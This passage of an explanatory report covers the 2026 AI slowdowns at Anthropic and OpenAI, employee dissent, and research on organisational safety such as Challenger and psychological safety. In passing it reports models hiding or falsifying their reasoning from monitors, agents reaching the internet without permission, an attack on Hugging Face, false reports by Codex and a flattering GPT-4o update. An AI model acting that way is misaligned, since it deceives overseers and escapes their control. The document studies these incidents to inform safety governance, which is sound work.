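On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its latest AI model. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

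Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities as well, and both changes may last longer than the delay.

Smaller-scale research continued, though. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still have made as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace, or 77% more than in the previous year.

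The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that the smaller-scale research would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. Anthropic's competitors also do not have to wait. But the delay could be worth it even if the next model is barely late, for example if the extra security stops someone from stealing it.

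Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its filing for a stock market listing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The author found the 14-day rule even less convincing. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from the rule and decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

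### Amodei's and Pachocki's proposals

Amodei had first called for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

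In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares research on their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from the current models, so an extra year or two, much longer than a six-week delay, could greatly reduce the danger.

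Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The limits would require other companies to agree, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and two people told Huamani that the companies feared this problem.

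Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published with the November delay. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards had fallen behind. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, several times longer than the 14-day wait Anthropic had adopted on its own.

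He also admitted that Anthropic speeds up the field by staying ahead, although he thought leading gave it more influence over other companies. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that careful companies could build it safely.

Pachocki reached a similar position at OpenAI. On 6 September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

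On 22 November he suggested that companies could agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave each correct token, so a lower value means better predictions. On samples of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. A newer model scored about 0.76 (47%) and had begun to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expected further major abilities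 to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%) but did not know what they would be.

He chose a measure that companies can take before they know what a model can do, which makes it useful for a limit. He acknowledges that companies' scores are not comparable because they test on different data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without any change in its perplexity. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still build a more dangerous model. He also did not specify the first limit, so nobody yet knows what OpenAI would have to give up.

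OpenAI took a small unilateral step by publishing its own scores, which Pachocki acknowledged gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The limit he proposed depends on other developers accepting it, and none had publicly done so at the time. Altman backed the idea and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

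Amodei and Pachocki disagree about why AI progress sped up in 2026. Amodei mostly credits AI's help with research, whereas Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If Pachocki is right, requiring developers to wait before using a new model for research would slow progress less than Amodei hopes, and limiting the models themselves would matter more. Pachocki does expect automation to become more important, and thinks AI might help find better training methods as early as 2027.

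### The problem of slowing down alone

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies compete for customers worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one races ahead, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also creates a danger that takes 2 points from each of them.

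| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 6 points instead of 5 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 5 each they would get if both slowed down.

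A law can change this. Suppose the government fined each racing company 2 points. If B slowed down, A would get 4 points by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B raced, A would get −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both companies would then prefer to slow down. This is the logic behind Amodei's request for legislation.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If each company that races lowers both companies' scores by 4 points instead of 2, A does better by slowing down even when B races, scoring −2 instead of −3. A company that believed this would not need to wait for others before slowing down. Executives talk mostly about competition, but some of their disagreement with employees who want to stop may therefore be about the size of the danger.

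Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier than in the table, but each still has to know what the other is doing. Freedman told Axios that the strength of the companies' efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Embedded evaluators could help if companies trusted the evaluators' reports about rivals.

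The two most influential governments, those of the US and China, were not eager to impose a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. However, on 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord emphasises self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not penalise companies for racing.

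### Disagreement among employees

Employees had begun the debate inside the companies before the chief executives joined it publicly. Huamani spoke to a dozen AI employees in September. Nine described gatherings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after the Hugging Face attack, where many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast. Six said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon "took the group chat public".

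These employees evidently felt able to talk to one another and to their leaders. But the *Financial Times* soon reported that Amodei and Altman's promises had surprised staff, and that people close to the companies said very little was ready for carrying them out. Many employees agreed on the need to slow down but feared the effect on their own work. The text of the report appears in El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas*.

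The outside evaluators caused the most friction. Amodei wanted them to have company laptops, office access and internal tools. Some staff at both companies worried that this would expose their most valuable technology. OpenAI had been restricting even its own employees' access to protect trade secrets and prevent tampering with its systems. The company dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information less than three weeks after Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea".

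OpenAI told the newspaper that its approach was more pragmatic than Anthropic's, pointing out that it had already paused some training while Anthropic had not stopped its research. The criticism was fair in September, before Anthropic delayed its next model. By December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access had not entirely survived "contact with reality" at either company, because even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to hide.

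On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a more serious disagreement. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

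Several employees told Mills that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and those who knew the models well feared that leaders would put profit first. Mills had two dozen sources, a large number for a story like this, but some worked outside the two companies, and nobody knows how many employees agree with them. It is also easier to call for an end to training anonymously than in a meeting with the people whose jobs depend on it.

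One compromise under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies and offer customers only limited products built with them. This would make misuse by the public harder, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models. It could also widen the gap between what the companies' own researchers can use and what everyone else knows about. In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

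Anthropic announced its six-week delay six days after Mills's article, but the article cannot have caused the delay, because the company had disclosed the decision to investors in October. Employees may have influenced the decision before then. No published account describes the meeting at which Anthropic's leaders decided, who argued for the delay, or whether anyone asked for a longer one.

### Accusations of self-interest

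Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to appear responsible. It began trading on the stock market on 19 November after raising about $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* interprets the rise as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to attribute. Anthropic continued to release products during the autumn, including two new models ten days before the listing.

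Slowing down may still have had drawbacks. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises had unsettled some of the businesses that rely on them.

A harsher accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing such a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. But a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, and a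 limit on new models would tend to preserve the current ranking of AI companies, in which Anthropic is near the top.

Some details of Amodei's plan count against the accusation. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he thinks a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm. A company looking mainly for protection would be more likely to ask for one weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

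In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the company that was winning the race. Amodei seems to have accepted part of this objection by November, when he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Representative Greg Casar thinks even a law that slowed development would not be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

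Mowshowitz supported much of the proposed legislation but thought Amodei had not justified its underlying belief that companies can build far more powerful AI safely if they are careful enough. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz could find no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. An Anthropic researcher who already thinks it is wrong can cite Amodei's promise, but there is no agreed test result that would oblige the company to stop.

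## What the cases share, where they differ, and what research on organisations adds

Somebody inside the company objected in nearly every case from Bard to the slowdowns of 2026. A few of these objections changed the outcome, but most did not. The table compares the cases, with two rows for GPT-4o because OpenAI made two decisions about it.

| Case | Source of urgency | What leaders did | Who objected, and how | What the company decided | What it corrected later |
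|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard, 2023 | ChatGPT's success | Sped up product reviews | Testers, in internal messages; two reviewers, in a risk evaluation | To release Bard as a limited experiment | No known change to the review process |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o launch, 2024 | A launch date chosen before testing began | Allowed one week of tests, with an older version in reserve | Employees, who complained about the schedule | To launch on time | Promised more time, but gave some testers of a 2025 model less than a week |
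| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, 2025 | No known deadline; a wish to keep users coming back | Weighed testers' doubts against user data | Expert testers, after trying the model | To release the update | Withdrew it within days and changed the launch rules |
| OpenAI, Codex, 2025 | Rival coding tools | Merged two teams and lent them engineers | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | To launch after seven weeks, with the agent kept offline | Nothing known |
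| xAI, Grok, 2025–26 | Catching up with rivals; Musk's demands | Changed Grok's instructions and promoted a measure of usage | Devin Kim, in reports and a briefing; X's safety staff, in meetings and messages | To release Grok 4 without a system card and add image editing to X | Stopped the antisemitic posts within a day; restricted images only after a scandal |
| Anthropic, safety policy, 2026 | Rivals with weaker safeguards | Argued that pausing alone would not help | Two researchers, who resigned over wider concerns; colleagues, in public posts | To drop its general promise to pause | Several further revisions |
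| OpenAI, Hugging Face, 2026 | No known deadline; reported pressure to ship models on time | Restarted tests two days after finding a serious compromise | Two employees, who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring | To keep testing | Paused some training and began writing rules on escalation and stopping |
| OpenAI, treatment of critics, 2024–26 | Competition and fear of leaks | Tied equity to silence; later fired staff over their handling of information | Former and current staff, in open letters | To let the dismissals stand | Dropped the exit terms in 2024 and expanded its policy on raising concerns |
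| OpenAI and Anthropic, slowdowns, 2026 | Rivals, and AI that speeds up its own development | Called for a slower industry | More than 1,100 AI company employees, in an open letter | To delay some training and scrap one release | Too early to say |

### Rivals and launch dates

Competition appears in most rows, but it cannot explain the differences between the cases, because every frontier developer has rivals. A fair test would need a company that builds similar models but has no competitors. Google before ChatGPT comes closest. It kept its chatbot Meena from the public in 2020 and released Bard under pressure three years later. By then, however, ChatGPT had also shown that many people would put up with an unreliable chatbot.

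The GPT-4o launch in 2024 is the only case here in which a fixed launch date clearly cut into safety testing. Codex had a launch date too, but nobody has reported that it shortened the tests. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, so companies do not always keep to a planned launch date.

Some research on business decisions suggests that speed and care can go together. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined how eight computer firms made major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product, while their industry was changing rapidly. Eisenhardt's group interviewed every member of each firm's top team and built a timeline of each decision. Four firms took six weeks to four months to decide, and the other four took six to 18 months.

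The fast firms used more information than the slow ones. They relied more on current information about orders, cash, engineering progress and competitors' moves than on forecasts. They compared several options at once, and their chief executives took advice from one or two very experienced colleagues. Arguments did not slow a firm down if it had a way of settling them. The fast firms also did better commercially, while one of the slow ones went bankrupt.

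Eisenhardt argues that people with a ready alternative are less attached to their favourite option and act faster on bad news about it. One of the fast firms she studied negotiated with several partners at once, and when its first choice dropped out it quickly made a deal with the second. OpenAI did something similar in 2024 when it kept an earlier version of GPT-4o ready in case the newest one failed its tests.

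The comparison with AI developers has limits. Even the fastest of these decisions took six weeks, far longer than OpenAI's week of tests or its two-day restart in July 2026. Eisenhardt measured success by sales, profits and executives' own ratings, and she called the evidence that speed improved performance "tenuous". She also warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors.

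Her fast firms also had current information about the things that could ruin them, such as running out of cash. OpenAI had plenty of current data on how users liked the GPT-4o update, but it had no launch test for flattery. A company can make quick decisions using a lot of data and still know very little about the danger.

Eisenhardt cites laboratory experiments on time pressure, which found that when time is short, comparing several options briefly is more efficient than studying one in depth. This approach works well for choosing between versions of a model, but it is likely to miss a fault that appears only after long conversations or weeks of expert probing.

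Later research has not settled whether speed helps. Judge and Miller found that faster decisions were associated with better performance only in fast-moving industries. Shepherd (2020) notes that the few studies of decision speed have conflicting results, with one finding that speed harmed new ventures. None of this work measured accidents, the outcome that matters most for safety deliberation.

Companies may also create some of their own urgency. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) drew on 19 months of observation inside an internet start-up. They concluded that the need for speed, which researchers usually treat as imposed by the market, can also result from a company's own past emphasis on speed. They called this a speed trap. At an AI developer, for example, each quick release could lead customers and investors to expect the next one sooner.

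Anthropic's early testing schedule is a small example of urgency a company created for itself, and Anthropic needed no agreement from competitors to relax it. Nobody has measured how much of the industry's hurry has similar origins, but if much of it does, companies can do more on their own than the prisoner's dilemma argument implies.

### Warnings that leaders heard but outweighed

OpenAI's leaders heard at least part of a warning before each of the two GPT-4o decisions and went ahead. Google's leaders may have done the same with Bard, if they knew that reviewers had recommended against it. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, and in that case the researchers had worse safety test results to support them.

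The best-studied decision of this kind is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan spent ten years on a historical study of the decision and rejected the familiar account that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers.

In a chapter published by NASA (2006), Vaughan compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which she helped investigate. NASA halted flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not hold up the schedule to analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Before Challenger, the problem was damage to rubber seals, and before Columbia it was insulating foam that broke off and hit the vehicle.

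On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold weather by teleconference. Engineers normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that this time managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers did not have enough data to do so, and they argued up to a point and then fell silent.

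The testers of the 2025 GPT-4o update were in a similar position, because OpenAI treated release as the default. In both cases people could voice doubts, but the burden of proof was on them. OpenAI has since reversed that burden for its most severe security alerts.

Vaughan also explains how people come to discount warning signs. Some signs at NASA were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one without, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, appearing so often that they seemed to show the machine was working as expected. The security alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 fits the last description, since it reported hacking during a test of hacking.

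Her account fits some of the other cases less well. Anthropic's leaders publicly described the danger, rather than coming to see it as normal, and argued that stopping while rivals continued would make it worse. If they are wrong, the mistake is in their reasoning about rivals, and better handling of warning signs would not correct it.

Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. Each change in the GPT-4o update looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Giving testers more power to stop a release would help with such faults only if they also tested the combined version, as they did with GPT-4o.

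### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Employees' knowledge clearly failed to reach decision-makers before the Hugging Face attack. At X, safety staff warned their managers about image tools but struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. Access to decision-makers is not enough, however. Devin Kim briefed Musk in person, and Jan Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner both wrote to OpenAI's board, but none of them got what he wanted.

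Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is, without anyone intending to conceal it. NASA held a formal four-level review before each launch, open to all and designed to challenge the engineers' conclusions. But the upper levels depended on the project teams for information. Once the teams had decided the damage was acceptable, each level passed that judgement on.

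Her finding is a reason to doubt that adding review committees would solve the problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also works from reports that other staff write. If a team leaves out an odd observation because it seems unimportant, a second committee reading the same report will miss it too.

Procedure can also block a warning. Foam struck Columbia during its launch, 16 days before it was due to return. Engineers tried to get satellite images of the damage, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed protocol. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had the opposite problem in June 2026, with too few rules on what to escalate. A company needs a clear route for warnings and managers who will accept a warning that arrives by another route.

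People may keep useful information to themselves even when no procedure stops them from sharing it. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) cites research by Stasser and Titus showing that groups spend most of their time discussing what all members already know. In 2026, several teams at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. Meeting together might not have led them to share it unless somebody had asked each team what unusual behaviour it had seen.

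### When people stay silent

Edmondson studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and talk about errors, and teams that did these things tended to perform better. A team's confidence in its own ability was not clearly associated with these habits once she controlled for psychological safety. The study found associations, so it does not rule out that success makes a team feel safe.

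She had earlier found large differences between teams in a single hospital. A nurse in one team told her that mistakes with drugs were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!" Both worked under the same official policies. French-Owen's happy memories of the Codex team and the complaints of safety testers could therefore both describe OpenAI accurately.

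Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be less willing to challenge one another. This is relevant to Anthropic, where Mrinank Sharma praised his colleagues' kindness and many staff share a sense of mission. People may find it easy to discuss existential risk with kind colleagues who share their purpose, but still find it hard to disappoint them the week before a launch.

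Fear was not the main reason for silence in the start-up that Perlow observed. The start-up appears to have been Versity.com, which put university lecture notes online and which she also followed for 19 months. According to Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003), Versity.com's founders and managers avoided disagreements because they wanted to work quickly and protect their relationships. The chief executive told Perlow about his concerns over the ethics of the main business but never fully voiced them within the company. The founders told her, but not him, that they increasingly doubted his motives for selling the company.

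Versity, once worth $125 million, went bankrupt. Perlow did not think silence alone had caused this, since the dotcom bubble had also burst. Her interviews at other organisations, including the military and nonprofits, convinced her that the problem was widespread, though such interviews cannot establish how often silence does serious damage.

Large companies can have similar trouble. *When ‘The Emperor Has No Clothes’* (Kaplan, 2017) looks at corporate beliefs and practices that let products reach the market despite evidence that they may fail.

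This research makes the absence of known objections to Codex harder to interpret. The team may have had no serious doubts, or people may have kept small ones to themselves because even a week's delay mattered. Versity's managers would probably have seemed united to an outsider too. But testers of Bard and GPT-4o did speak up, so silence cannot be the general explanation for what happened at AI developers.

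### Whether corrections last

Most of the corrections in the table followed public embarrassment. OpenAI changed its launch rules after users complained about flattery, its exit agreements after Vox published them, and its escalation rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Exceptions include the GPT-6.1 Astra decision and the work on Codex's false reports before its launch.

NASA's experience is a reason to be cautious about promises made after a failure. The commission that investigated Challenger wanted a central safety office with direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre's safety staff still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Funding rose after the accident but had fallen again by the time Columbia broke up 17 years later. NASA had also cut safety staff again, and successful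 flights had made the cuts look reasonable.

OpenAI may have forgotten its lesson faster, since within a year of launching GPT-4o it gave some testers less than a week to test o3. A company that relies on its staff to remember a lesson can lose it when they leave, and many of OpenAI's safety leaders have left.

Todd La Porte, a political scientist who contributed to the same NASA volume, thinks very reliable organisations need outside "watchers" such as investigating boards. Such organisations also reward people for finding and reporting errors. He adds that a space agency that never launches has failed too. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could become such watchers if they get the access they need.

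### Interviews with AI researchers

There is much less research on AI companies themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use.

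The interviews confirm that concern about the technology was common among these researchers well before the open letter of July 2026. They also give some evidence on production pressure. Researchers mentioned companies' financial reasons for releasing such systems in ten interviews, and the competitive advantage of keeping them secret in 12. Pressure from rivals can therefore lead companies to release less to the public as well as more. If they released less, outsiders would see fewer rushed launches, but companies would be making the risky decisions out of public view.

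But the study was about automating research, not whether staff can object to a decision. Only about one in seven of the 182 people the researchers invited took part, and those worried about the subject may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The researchers found ten of the participants through personal networks and recommendations.

### What safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers far more than safety culture. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, including system cards, company policies and news reports. It also sent each company a survey. Five replied, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began.

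Seven outside experts graded the companies on six subjects, each covering several of the index's 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every subject. The experts could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
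| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |

The index is useful for tracking changes in published commitments. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so Anthropic's revision in February was part of a wider retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the result as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments replaced it.

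Only one of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators deals directly with whether staff feel able to report concerns. The experts judged it from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents, and counted it towards the governance grade, so a reader cannot work out what any company scored for culture alone. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

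Its survey went to the companies rather than their staff, but the experts sometimes looked beyond official answers. They considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

OpenAI's grade for risk assessment shows how much such a rating can miss, since a good grade for testing did not mean that the tests were safely contained. The company scored slightly higher than its rivals because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence eight days after OpenAI's agents first accessed the internet without permission, when nobody outside the company knew about it yet. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. No panel could have graded OpenAI on facts it had not disclosed, and the index did advise the company to assess the risks of internal use before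 that use began.

Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company answered the survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably oppose that call and still run careful safety reviews.

The earlier ratings by Stelling and colleagues are narrower and cover only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The median company scored 18% overall. A company that combined the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the median company could have scored much higher by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent, because the index took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling's study.

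The results of Stelling's study and the index differ more for xAI. Its document scored as well as Anthropic's on risk culture in the study, but the company got an F for governance in the index. The index was based on news reports and past incidents as well as the document. Neither method can detect whether a manager removes a recommendation from a risk evaluation, or whether an employee on call feels entitled to stop a test on a Saturday.

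### Other explanations for the same evidence

Much of the criticism comes from former employees, who are not a typical group. Some findings do not depend on them. OpenAI itself admitted that it had overridden its testers in 2025 and missed early signals in 2026, and Google's employees criticised Bard while they still worked there. Other claims depend heavily on former employees, especially the remark that safety was "a dead org" at xAI and David Robinson's broader judgement of OpenAI's culture. Not everyone who leaves is a critic, as French-Owen's memoir shows.

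Hindsight also makes critics look better, because a vague doubt sounds like a clear warning once something has gone wrong. Even Perlow, a trained observer, recognised the pattern of silence at Versity only towards the end, when she looked back at what people had told her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work*. Vaughan insists on reconstructing how each problem looked to the people dealing with it at the time.

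Records made before an outcome was known, such as the messages Bard's testers wrote, are the best protection against hindsight bias. That bias can also favour the company. Nobody is known to have been hurt by following Bard's advice on flying or diving, so the launch looks safer now than it may have looked to a careful reviewer in March 2023.

Careful decisions rarely become news, which distorts the picture further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer considers 200 releases and testers have doubts about 40. The company holds back 10 of those and releases the other 30, three of which turn out badly. Of the 160 releases that nobody questioned, four turn out badly.

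| Invented case | Releases | Bad outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers had doubts and the company went ahead | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Nobody had doubts | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |

The testers in this example are worth listening to, because a release they questioned is four times as likely to go wrong. But the company went ahead despite their doubts 27 times without visible harm, and a reporter who starts from the seven failures will not hear about those releases. The public will not hear about the ten releases the company held back either, unless it announces them. The published cases resemble the three failures in the first row. They show that overruling testers can be a mistake, but without the other figures nobody can tell how often.

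Fast growth may explain some of the problems that critics blame on competition, such as the confusion before the Hugging Face attack and the difficulties between X and xAI. The merger of X and xAI had also joined two companies with different staff and systems. Fast growth explains much less about the GPT-4o update, because the people in charge knew that the testers had doubts.

Google is the clearest counterexample, because it was cutting about 12,000 jobs in January 2023 while speeding up its reviews for Bard. Competition and rapid hiring are harder to separate as causes at OpenAI, because a company trying to keep up with its rivals has a strong reason to hire quickly.
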